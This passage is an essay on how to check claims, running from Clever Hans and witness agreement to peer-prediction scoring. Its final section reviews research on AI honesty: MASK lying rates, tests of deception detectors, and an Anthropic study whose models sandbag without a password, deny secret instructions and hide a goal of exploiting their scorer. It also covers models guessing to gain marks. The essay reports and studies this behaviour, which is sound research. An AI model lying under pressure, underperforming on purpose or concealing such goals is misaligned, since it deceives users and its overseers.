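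Pfungst took the horse's place in a laboratory, tapping with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of head movement, and nobody worked out what he was watching for. The strangers who had questioned Hans in good faith had therefore been giving him the same signal as von Osten, so their tests were not independent checks of von Osten's claim.

### What blinding adds to honesty

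Pfungst thought it highly improbable that von Osten had trained the horse to respond to signals or knew he was giving any. The commission had been right that von Osten was honest. But an honest questioner can promise not to signal and then do so without noticing. Even people who knew the horse was responding to their movements found them hard to suppress, and some found it almost impossible.

Blinding, as in a drug trial, makes this self-control unnecessary. A questioner who has not seen the card cannot give away the answer, whether by cheating or by moving his head unintentionally. Blinding someone also doesn't imply that he is dishonest, so an investigator can use it with people he trusts. The blinding has to be complete, as the small blinders showed.

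When the first tests with blinders failed, von Osten was surprised and furious with the horse, and Stumpf expected him to change his mind. But the next day von Osten was as convinced as ever, and he later forbade further experiments. Schillings, who had shown the horse to new guests daily, stopped believing that Hans could reason after seeing some early trials in which nobody knew the answers. He then helped with the investigation. A check can correct what listeners believe even when the speaker rejects it, but the speaker will go on making the same claim to new listeners.

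### Repeating the calculation

Pfungst could turn over a card and see the right answer. When a claim summarises decades of statistics, a checker may have to repeat the calculation. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published figures on public debt and growth in 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009. They reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1 per cent a year when public debt exceeded 90 per cent of annual output, while average growth at lower levels of debt was between 2.8 and 4.1 per cent. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the work to argue for cutting public debt.

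Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, repeated the calculation and found that the high-debt economies had grown by an average of 2.2 per cent. They blamed the discrepancy on coding errors, the omission of available data and inappropriate weighting of the averages.

The missing data came from Australia, Canada and New Zealand just after the Second World War, when all three had debts above the 90 per cent line. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7, 11.9 and 10.8 per cent in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9 per cent in the other. Yet Reinhart and Rogoff had included the United States' four high-debt years after the war, and its economy shrank in three of them. Herndon and colleagues found no explanation for the difference.

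Readers could not have discovered any of this by asking what Reinhart and Rogoff stood to gain. The recalculation could be done without knowing whether an omission was a mistake or a choice, but the difference affects what it shows. A coding error is wrong, while economists can disagree about which years to include and how to weight them. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged some mistakes but did not accept all of the criticism.

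Herndon and colleagues could not reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results from the data on the two economists' website, which did not show exactly which series, years and methods they had used. They succeeded only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet in April 2013, three years after publication. Sending it was some evidence of good faith, but the spreadsheet would have been just as informative if somebody had leaked it. The episode is therefore a better argument for publishing calculations than for trusting people who are willing to share them.

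A recalculation is also a claim that others can check. Critics challenged this one, and Pollin (2014) replied in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. The recalculation also tests only part of the original argument. For the purpose of the exercise, Herndon and colleagues accepted Reinhart and Rogoff's premise that high debt slows growth, although a recession can also push up debt. If the premise is wrong, correct arithmetic still won't show how debt affects growth.

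### Checks that share the speaker's fault

Suppose a surveyor's tape has stretched, so that a 101-metre boundary measures 100 metres. If she measures it again, she will get 100 again, and so will an honest colleague who borrows the tape. An inspector who used the same tape to recheck 200 of her measurements might find no discrepancies and conclude that at most 1.5 per cent of them were wrong, when all of them were.

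Sampling calculations apply only to the kinds of error that the check can expose. The inspector could find the fault in the tape by measuring something whose length he already knows before using the tape to check the surveyor's measurements. A shared assumption is harder to test this way, because people may not realise they have made it. For the same reason, a second informant is a poor check on the first if both learned the same wrong method.

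### Claims that nobody can check yet

An engineer says that a concrete vault for nuclear waste will stay watertight for 10,000 years. His listener can't wait to find out whether he is right. She may be able to have somebody check his calculations, but if another engineer disagrees with him, she needs some way to choose between them.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one expert over a rival, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. He considers the experts' track records as one kind of evidence. Track records are appealing because a layperson can sometimes judge the outcome of a claim without understanding the reasoning behind it. For example, a driver who cannot follow a mechanic's diagnosis can still tell whether the car starts.

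But a track record is a sample of past claims, so it supports conclusions only about claims of the same kind. Suppose the engineer has correctly predicted that each of 200 concrete tanks would stay watertight for 20 years. The listener can be fairly confident that he is wrong about such tanks at most 1.5 per cent of the time. But none of his predictions covered 10,000 years, so she cannot use the record to estimate his error rate for the vault. He may be relying on a rule about how concrete ages that works well for decades and fails after centuries.

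Some people may be better than others at working out what is true. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, looking for economists who accepted an unpopular theory about the first settlement of the Americas before it was vindicated, and investing in whatever they recommend. If they judged the evidence well in archaeology, they might do the same in economics.

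A general ability of this kind would give a listener some reason to trust an expert outside his own field. But one correct answer to a yes-or-no question is very weak evidence of it, since a guess has an even chance of being right. Even six out of six is compatible with an error rate of almost 40 per cent. If 64 economists each guessed the answers to six such questions, on average one of them would get all six right, so an investor who chose an economist for his perfect record could be choosing a lucky guesser.

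### Checks that begin with suspicion

Checking takes time and money, so people tend to check when they are suspicious. The commission of 1904 met because critics had accused von Osten and Schillings of trickery, so its members spent a lot of effort watching a man's hands and eyes. When a speaker has no motive to lie, people may never become suspicious, and so may never check the claim.

Suppose an office receives 200 claims from salesmen it distrusts and 800 from staff who gain nothing from a false claim. Ten per cent of the salesmen's claims are lies, because the salesmen do not expect an audit, and 5 per cent of the other claims are honest mistakes. If the office checks all 200 of the salesmen's claims, it will find all 20 lies. If it instead checks 200 of the 1,000 claims at random, it will find on average only 4 lies and 8 mistakes.

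Suspicion therefore finds more falsehoods for the same money in this case. But it leaves all 40 honest mistakes in place, and the office has no way of knowing they exist. It might even conclude from the audit that the trusted staff are the reliable ones, though it has never checked their claims. If it used 50 of its checks on a random sample of those claims, it would miss about 5 of the 20 lies and find two or three mistakes, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it well. Even a sample of 50 with no errors would be consistent with an error rate of about 6 per cent.

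Suspicion of a result can do similar damage. Suppose a researcher produces 100 estimates of how well various treatments work, and honest slips make five of them too high and five too low. These errors roughly cancel out in the average. She then rechecks her working only when a treatment looks disappointing, so she finds and corrects the five that are too low. Each correction is right, but the five remaining errors all make treatments look better than they are. She could avoid this by deciding which estimates to recheck before seeing any of them.

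## What agreement between informants shows

A listener who can't check a claim herself can ask a second person. If the two accounts match, she will usually be more inclined to believe the claim. How much she should trust the match depends on what could have produced it if the claim were false.

### Why liars find it hard to agree

In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders accuse a married woman of meeting a lover in her garden. Daniel separates the elders and asks each which tree the couple were under. One says a mastic and the other an oak, which exposes them as liars. Truthful witnesses would both have named the tree they saw, but liars who had not agreed on a tree beforehand could match only by luck. If the elders had seen a couple and honestly mistaken another woman for Susanna, they would have named the same tree and passed Daniel's test.

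Agreement on a detail is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Suppose the police are looking for a stolen painting that is equally likely to be in any of fifty places. Each of two informants has an even chance of knowing where it is and saying so; otherwise he names one of the fifty at random. If the first says it is in the boathouse, the police should be 51 per cent confident that it is there. If the second, questioned separately, also says the boathouse, their confidence should rise to 98 per cent. The chance that the first man picked his answer at random falls from 50 per cent to about 4.

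The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a similar model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), in which a witness either reports the truth or answers as if at random. The calculation is the same whether an unreliable witness is lying or guessing, but it assumes that nothing pushes unreliable witnesses towards the same answer. Sellers who all earn a commission on product B will all recommend it even if they have never met, so their agreement is worthless to a buyer. Liars can also rehearse a story together, and courts often keep witnesses out of the room until they testify so that they can't adjust their stories to match earlier testimony.

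### One source behind many informants

Honest people who share a source of error, like the surveyor and the colleague who borrowed her stretched tape, can agree on a precise detail and still be wrong. If a station clock runs ten minutes fast, fifty passengers questioned separately may all say that the 8.00 train left at 8.10.

A hiker asks villagers whether a mountain path is closed. Each villager says "closed" with probability 0.8 if it is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so one answer of "closed" has a likelihood ratio of 4. If three villagers answer independently and all say "closed", the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64.

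Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all the villagers are repeating what the innkeeper told them, and that he is no more reliable than they are. If the path is closed, three villagers will all say so with probability 0.8 × 0.8³ + 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.57. If it is open, they will all say "closed" with probability 0.8 × 0.2³ + 0.2 × 0.2, or about 0.046. The ratio is therefore only about 12. The last column of the table shows how confident the hiker should be if she started at even odds.

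| Villagers who all say "closed" | Ratio if they are independent | Ratio with a 20% chance of one source | Confidence with a 20% chance of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 16 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 3 | 64 | 12.3 | 92% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10.5 | 91% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 6.1 | 86% |
| 17 | about 17 billion | 4.5 | 82% |

The ratio peaks at three villagers and then falls towards 4, the ratio for the innkeeper's word alone. It falls because long runs of agreement are unusual among independent people who are each wrong one time in five. If the path is closed, ten independent villagers would all say so only about 11 per cent of the time, whereas ten people repeating the innkeeper would always agree. The chance that the villagers share a source therefore rises from 20 per cent to about 32 per cent after three matching answers, and to 70 per cent after ten.

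In this model, the hiker would learn more if one of the ten disagreed. A single "open" would prove that they were not all repeating the innkeeper, and the nine remaining answers would count as independent. The ratio would then be about 65,000 instead of 6. Real gossip seldom reaches everybody, so in practice one dissenter is weaker evidence of independence. It would still help the hiker to ask each villager how he knows, since three people who have walked to the barrier are better evidence than ten who heard about it at the inn.

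### Evidence that is too good to be true

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern when they modelled police line-ups. Using figures from an earlier experiment, they assumed a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They added a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out or the staff steer witnesses towards him. In a biased line-up, each witness picks him 90 per cent of the time, whether or not he is guilty.

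If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at about 94 per cent after three unanimous witnesses, then declines with each further witness who agrees. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

With enough witnesses, confidence in the suspect's guilt falls back to 50 per cent, while the hiker's confidence never falls below 80 per cent. They differ because the innkeeper knows something about the path, whereas a choice from a line-up this biased carries no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues also consider a fault that makes each observation less accurate but still useful. In that case, confidence falls as the fault becomes apparent, then rises again as the weak evidence accumulates. Their main model allows only for a fair line-up or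 a badly biased one, and they note that real line-ups may be slightly biased.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges. According to the Talmud, if the judges unanimously found a defendant guilty, he went free. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule had a sound statistical basis, because unanimity among so many judges suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial. Their figures come partly from studies of modern juries, and they concede that judges who confer are not independent. The Talmud itself explains the rule differently, by saying that a sentence had to wait until the next day in case somebody found a new point for the defence.

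### Seventeen witnesses and one wrong man

In one case in Borchard's collection of wrongful convictions, seventeen witnesses identified a man as the person who had passed bad cheques. After the police caught the real culprit, the prosecutor saw the two men together in court and wondered how so many people could have been wrong. Epstein quotes the prosecutor's recollection that the men differed in height by several inches and that "there wasn't a similarity about them".

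The witnesses are very unlikely to have made seventeen separate mistakes. If each had a 13 per cent chance of picking an innocent suspect, as in Gunn and colleagues' fair line-up, the chance of all seventeen doing so independently would be less than one in 500 trillion. The prosecution might have left out other witnesses who failed to identify him, but it would have needed to start with about 130 witnesses to expect seventeen such errors.

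The seventeen probably weren't lying either, unless they had conspired. Some shared influence probably led them all to identify the same man. They might have seen him under arrest, or heard that other people had already identified him. The influence can't have been a strong resemblance between him and the culprit, given what the prosecutor saw. An eighteenth witness exposed to the same influence would have added almost nothing to the case.

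### The weapons Iraq did not have

Before the American-led invasion of 2003, some of Iraq's leaders thought the country might still have weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Saddam's cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali for ordering a chemical attack on Kurds, was convinced the weapons were gone, according to DVIDS's *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*, a US military news article about a study of the period. The article says many of his colleagues never stopped believing the weapons existed.

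In interviews after the war, a number of senior officials said they had thought hidden weapons possible, though none admitted to having direct knowledge of any. They found it plausible that another unit had them, because the regime was secretive and kept its organisations apart. People often tell a stronger version than these interviews support, in which officers each knew that their own unit had no chemical weapons but were sure that another unit did.

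They also shared other reasons to believe that Iraq still had chemical weapons. Iraq had used them in the 1980s, and many people expected it to need them again against Iran. When Saddam told senior colleagues that Iraq had none, he also refused to dispel doubts abroad, in case Israel took this as an invitation to attack. The final report of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, says that Saddam ordered the secret destruction of large numbers of undeclared weapons in July 1991. Iraq failed to document this, so an official who remembered the weapons had few records to show that they were gone.

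At least one senior official was also influenced by how confident Western governments seemed. If a Western analyst had interviewed him before the war and treated his belief as confirmation, the analyst would have counted his own government's claim twice.

If an analyst had questioned ten such officers separately, all ten might have sincerely said that other units probably had the weapons. Their agreement would have been much weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were drawing the same inference from the same background. Each officer knew far more about his own unit. If the analyst had asked only about that, ten reports of "we have none" would have been based on knowledge of ten different units and pointed towards the truth.

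### Rewarding informants for sincere answers

Economists have found ways to use agreement as an incentive when nobody can check the answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed one, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). An organiser uses each informant's report to forecast what another informant will say, then pays the first informant according to the forecast's accuracy.

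Suppose a website asks two diners to rate a restaurant. Half of all restaurants are good, and a diner enjoys his meal 80 per cent of the time at a good restaurant and 20 per cent at a bad one. If the first diner enjoyed his meal, there is a 68 per cent chance that the second did too. If he didn't, the chance is 32 per cent. The website turns the first diner's rating into one of these forecasts and scores it with the prize scheme described earlier for valuers.

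If the first diner had a good meal and expects the second to be honest, he has a 78 per cent chance of winning the prize by telling the truth and a 65 per cent chance by lying. But if the two diners agree always to say "good", each wins 90 per cent of the time. So the incentive to be honest depends on each diner expecting the other to be honest.

The website also has to know in advance how common good restaurants and good meals are. Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, removed this requirement. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, describes a survey in which respondents give their own answer and also predict how other people will answer. The score for an answer is

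log (share of people who gave the answer / average share that people predicted).

An answer scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted on average, even if only a minority gave it. The average is a geometric mean, and respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use a survey about exaggerating tax deductions to explain why this favours honesty. People tend to treat their own behaviour as evidence of what others do. Suppose those who have exaggerated think that 60 per cent of people have, while those who haven't put it at 30 per cent. A woman who has exaggerated expects the average prediction to fall between these figures, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. If she knows what both groups predict, she can expect to score about 0.28 for "yes" and −0.22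 for "no". Someone who has never exaggerated expects "no" to score better, for the same reason.

Weaver and Prelec tested the method on 133 people with a list of 72 names and terms, 24 of which did not exist. Participants said which ones they recognised and estimated how many others would recognise each. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each. In the other, the experimenters asked for honest answers and awarded the same prizes at random. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

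Participants paid by their scores claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the ordinary control group, and about as many real ones, even when they earned the 10 cents. They also took almost a minute longer over the questionnaire, which suggests the method reduced carelessness as well as deliberate exaggeration. The theory assumes that people reason like ideal statisticians, and it allows for other stable patterns of answers besides honest ones. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge both problems, but the experiment gives some reason to think the method can work despite them.

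A sincerely mistaken person does not learn from either method that he is wrong. If he believes an invented scientist is real, he can expect to score best by saying so. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a school test, where a wrong answer does not mean the student intended to make a mistake. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on combining expert opinions, likewise separates the goal of making experts truthful from that of allowing for how well informed they are.

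### When a minority knows better

The predictions in a truth-serum survey can also help a listener find the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, presumably because Philadelphia is a large, famous city in the state. Giving more weight to confident people did not help, because the two sides were about equally confident.

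Those who said yes thought that nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, since people who know that Harrisburg is the capital can easily see why others would choose Philadelphia. Suppose 65 per cent say yes and on average predict 90 per cent agreement, while the other 35 per cent say no and on average predict that 70 per cent will say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 83 per cent, well above the actual 65. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, and Prelec and colleagues' rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer.

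They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which they had recorded respondents' confidence, it made 24 per cent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22 per cent fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, though this difference could have been due to chance.

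The surprisingly popular rule improved on a majority vote by 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, people mostly predicted that others would split almost evenly, so the rule had fewer chances to overturn the majority. Majority votes undervalued expensive art because people know such works are rare. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to put a work in the higher range.

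The rule depends on informants like al-Majid, who said after the war that many people in the ruling circle had always disagreed with him about Iraq's weapons. If enough officials had known what he knew and felt free to answer, more of them might have said "none" in a survey than their colleagues expected.

But a misinformed minority can also foresee what the majority will say. Suppose 94 per cent of people say that astronauts landed on the Moon and predict 98 per cent agreement, while 6 per cent say the landings were faked and predict that 90 per cent will disagree with them. On average, people predict that about 2.5 per cent will say "faked". Because 6 per cent actually say it, the rule would select that answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule finds the answer best supported by the available evidence, but the proof holds only if people interpret that evidence as the model assumes.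 A listener therefore needs some reason to think that the people who expect to be outnumbered are better informed, and not just used to being contradicted.

The rule cannot recover a fact that none of the informants has any evidence for. All fifty passengers at the station say that the train left at 8.10, and each expects the others to say the same, so no answer is more popular than predicted. Asking another fifty would not change that. Prelec and colleagues accept that the best answer may be wrong when the evidence is incomplete or misleading. They suggest asking people what is more likely "given current evidence", but the passengers could answer that question correctly and still be wrong about when the train left.

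## Whether an AI system's false statement is a lie, a mistake or a guess

A travel company's chatbot tells a customer that October is a dry month in Bangkok, when it is one of the wettest. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to reply in ordinary language, and the company has instructed it to fill the October tours. If a human agent had said this, the customer could wonder whether he was lying, mistaken or guessing. To answer the same question about the chatbot, she needs a way to find out what the model believes.

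Testers usually check by asking again without the pressure. They open a new conversation, leave out the company's instructions and ask several times how wet Bangkok is in October. If the model answers "wet" every time, the reply to the customer contradicted its usual answer, which is evidence of a lie. If it answers "dry" every time, the reply looks like an honest mistake. If its answers vary, it has no settled belief and was probably guessing.

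### What it means for a model to believe something

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris if she asks the way to the French capital.

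*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a similar view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what the agent believes, and consistent answers alone would not prove that a model has one.

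Whether models have beliefs is still disputed. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, and take this as support for speaking of beliefs. A sceptic could object that an encyclopedia is consistent too, though a model, unlike an encyclopedia, can apply the same fact to many different tasks, such as giving directions. Sincerity is harder to establish than belief, because a lie in the sense used here also requires an intention that the listener believe the statement.

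Even a sceptic can use the test to separate false answers that disappear when the pressure is removed from those that remain. The travel company could correct the first kind by changing its instructions, but no instruction to be honest would correct the second.

### Scoring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren and colleagues, who work mainly at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built MASK to measure lying on a large scale. It contains 1,500 examples, each with a claim whose truth is known and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. In one, the model plays a member of Joe Biden's campaign staff, and a voter asks whether Biden kept a promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person.

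For most examples, the researchers also ask the model a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. A second model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate score for accuracy, so a model can be wrong about student debt and still be honest.

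In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of the examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and xAI's Grok 2 in 63 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's classification 83.6 per cent of the time.

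These rates do not show how often models lie in ordinary use, because contributors wrote the prompts to trip up a particular list of models, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples. Scores on the leaderboard have since risen. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82 per cent for honesty and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 95 per cent. The best score is about 96 per cent.

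MASK's honesty score counts every reply that is not a lie, including evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Scale Labs puts these at 25 to 35 per cent of replies, so a model that scores 96 may have plainly stated its belief in as few as 61 per cent of the examples. Guessing can also raise the score. If a model's neutral answers vary from one attempt to the next, it has no consistent belief to contradict, so MASK does not record a lie.

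At least one developer, xAI, has made MASK a condition for releasing models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, reports that xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent. Its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9 per cent, but xAI released it anyway, arguing that few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI still runs the test and included MASK results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on 12 August, which a revision corrected five days later.

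### When a prompt changes the belief

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test methods for detecting when a model is trying to deceive someone. This required examples they could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they concluded that nobody yet has enough of them.

Behaviour can mislead people without any plan to mislead them. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to relieve itself, then play in the garden. It may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may also be following a habit, without trying to make them believe anything.

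Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is lying. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not lying. If newer models recognise the test as fiction, they may not be lying either, and their scores may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real president.

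For honest mistakes, the main difficulty is that a prompt may change what the model believes. Suppose a museum guide tells visitors on Monday that a vase is Roman. On Tuesday the director tells him it is a modern copy, and he passes this on to the next group. His two statements are contradictory, but he has not lied. If the director was wrong, the guide made an honest mistake on Tuesday.

Smith and colleagues looked for the same effect in Gemini. They used its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell it that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then introduced itself as Qwen, which looks like a lie about its identity when compared with its usual answer. But the researchers could get Gemini to give up the claim only through long questioning with convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's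 safeguards.

Smith and colleagues compared this with prompts that invited pretence. After a MASK scenario, telling Gemini "You can stop roleplaying now" and asking it to describe itself almost always restored its normal identity. This also worked when the system prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen", but not when it had simply said that the model was Qwen. Gemini did not adopt the identities of obviously fictional characters or political figures in the same way. They conclude that a plausible prompt can change the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer is honest.

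Another explanation is that Gemini has learned to obey its system prompt over a long conversation, and that "you are Qwen" is a firmer instruction than "pretend". Smith and colleagues find this explanation poor because the milder wording had such a different effect. That comparison supports them but does not settle the matter, since a model keeping up a lie would also resist questioning. They acknowledge that questioning may fail in such cases.

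The travel company's chatbot could mislead its customer in the same way. If its instructions say that October is Bangkok's dry season, the model may have accepted this, as the museum guide accepted the director's word. A tester who asked the question without those instructions would get the answer "wet" and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had lied. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by leaving out prompts that claim new evidence. A developer who finds that the two answers conflict should read the instructions before trying to make the model more honest, because the falsehood may have come from whoever wrote them.

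A model's actions can be better evidence of what it believes than its answers to further questions. A model that only converses has little chance to act against its own words, so Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that carry out tasks. If the chatbot also ordered supplies for the tours and bought umbrellas for October, its orders would contradict what it had told the customer.

### Detecting lies without knowing the truth

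In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic compared many ways of making models more honest and of detecting their lies, using five settings. They did not let any method use the correct answers for the cases it was tested on, because lie detection would be most useful when nobody can check those answers.

| Setting | What the model did | Evidence that it knew better |
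|---|---|---|
| MASK | Made false statements while playing a role | It answered correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful requests | Chose wrong answers when the user mentioned a harmful purpose | It answered the same questions correctly when asked neutrally |
| Password | Got mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contained a password | It solved them with the password |
| Secret instruction | Denied knowing about a coded instruction | It obeyed such instructions |
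| Hidden goal | Denied trying to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers | It sometimes revealed the goal under unusual prompts |

Before any treatment, the models were honest 27 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues then trained them on conversations in which a model admits that it has deceptive instructions or that it has just lied. This raised the average to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt announcing an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65. The training did not include the correct answers for the five settings, so the improvement is also evidence that the models already knew some of those answers.

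The simplest way to detect lies was to show a model a transcript of its own reply and ask whether it contained anything false. Given one lie and one honest reply chosen at random, the model would rate the lie as more suspicious about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Honesty training and prompting raised this to 88 per cent. Methods that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse.

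A confession was sometimes weak evidence. In the password setting, the researchers had the model write the next part of the conversation. It wrote that its solution was wrong in 77 per cent of the cases where the solution was wrong, but also in 40 per cent of the cases where it was right. A confession was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely when the solution was wrong as when it was right.

Wang and colleagues call a statement a lie if the model believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access only to the model. If a model consistently believes that Toronto is the capital of France and says so, they do not count the statement as a lie, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

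Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 850 are true, 30 are lies and 120 are honest mistakes. A perfect lie detector flags the 30 lies, leaving 970 answers, of which 120 are false. A user's confidence in an unflagged answer should therefore rise only from 85 per cent to about 88. She might well trust these answers more than that because they passed the test.

The detectors in this study could catch some honest mistakes, because Wang and colleagues also count an error as a lie if the model made it while temporarily confused and would recognise it as false. Most of the detectors flagged around 5 per cent of replies to ordinary requests, and some of the flagged replies contained inaccuracies. A second look can therefore reveal slips like the bookkeeper's dropped digit, but not a settled false belief like her outdated exchange rate.

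### Guesses that earn marks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. Because the answers varied, they look more like guesses than mistaken beliefs.

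Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect that there are many more she has not seen. Similarly, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the text indicates how many the model is missing. If that share is 20 per cent, the team expects the model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays after this stage, even if every document was accurate.

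*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no notion of truth apart from the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacked, even a true one. The 2025 paper can limit errors to false statements, which is closer to what a listener cares about.

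Developers could use the second stage of training to teach the model to admit ignorance. But they compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers this way.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and 30 wrong, and scores 70. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, even though it made 30 false statements.

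Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a wrong answer loses three points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75. The expected score is 0.6 points at 90 per cent confidence and −1 at 50 per cent. The guessing model's total falls from 70 to −20, while the other model's stays at 60.

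Answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of t if the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t). The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but its formula gives 3. As with the valuers at the auction house, who faced the same threshold, the penalty would discourage guesses but not prevent confident mistakes. Training a model on these scores might reduce its overconfidence, but only on questions to which the developers had the right answers.

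One can also question how much of the problem comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but they do not show by experiment that changing the tests would reduce fabricated answers. They concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. These categories leave out partial answers such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been a true and useful answer about the birthday, and they treat all errors alike, although some do far more harm than others.

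Some fabricated answers are not random guesses. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and counted correctly. A model that can work out the answer should do so, and a penalty that only trained it to say "I don't know" would waste that ability.

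Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much the choice of grading can matter. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. A newer model, GPT-5 thinking mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. Right-or-wrong grading puts the older model slightly ahead. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, the older model would score −201 per hundred questions and the newer one −56, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

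In November 2025 the company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one. In the first round, only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones. This confirms that the models were answering when they should have abstained, but not that right-or-wrong grading caused them to do so.

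### Training rewards as incentives

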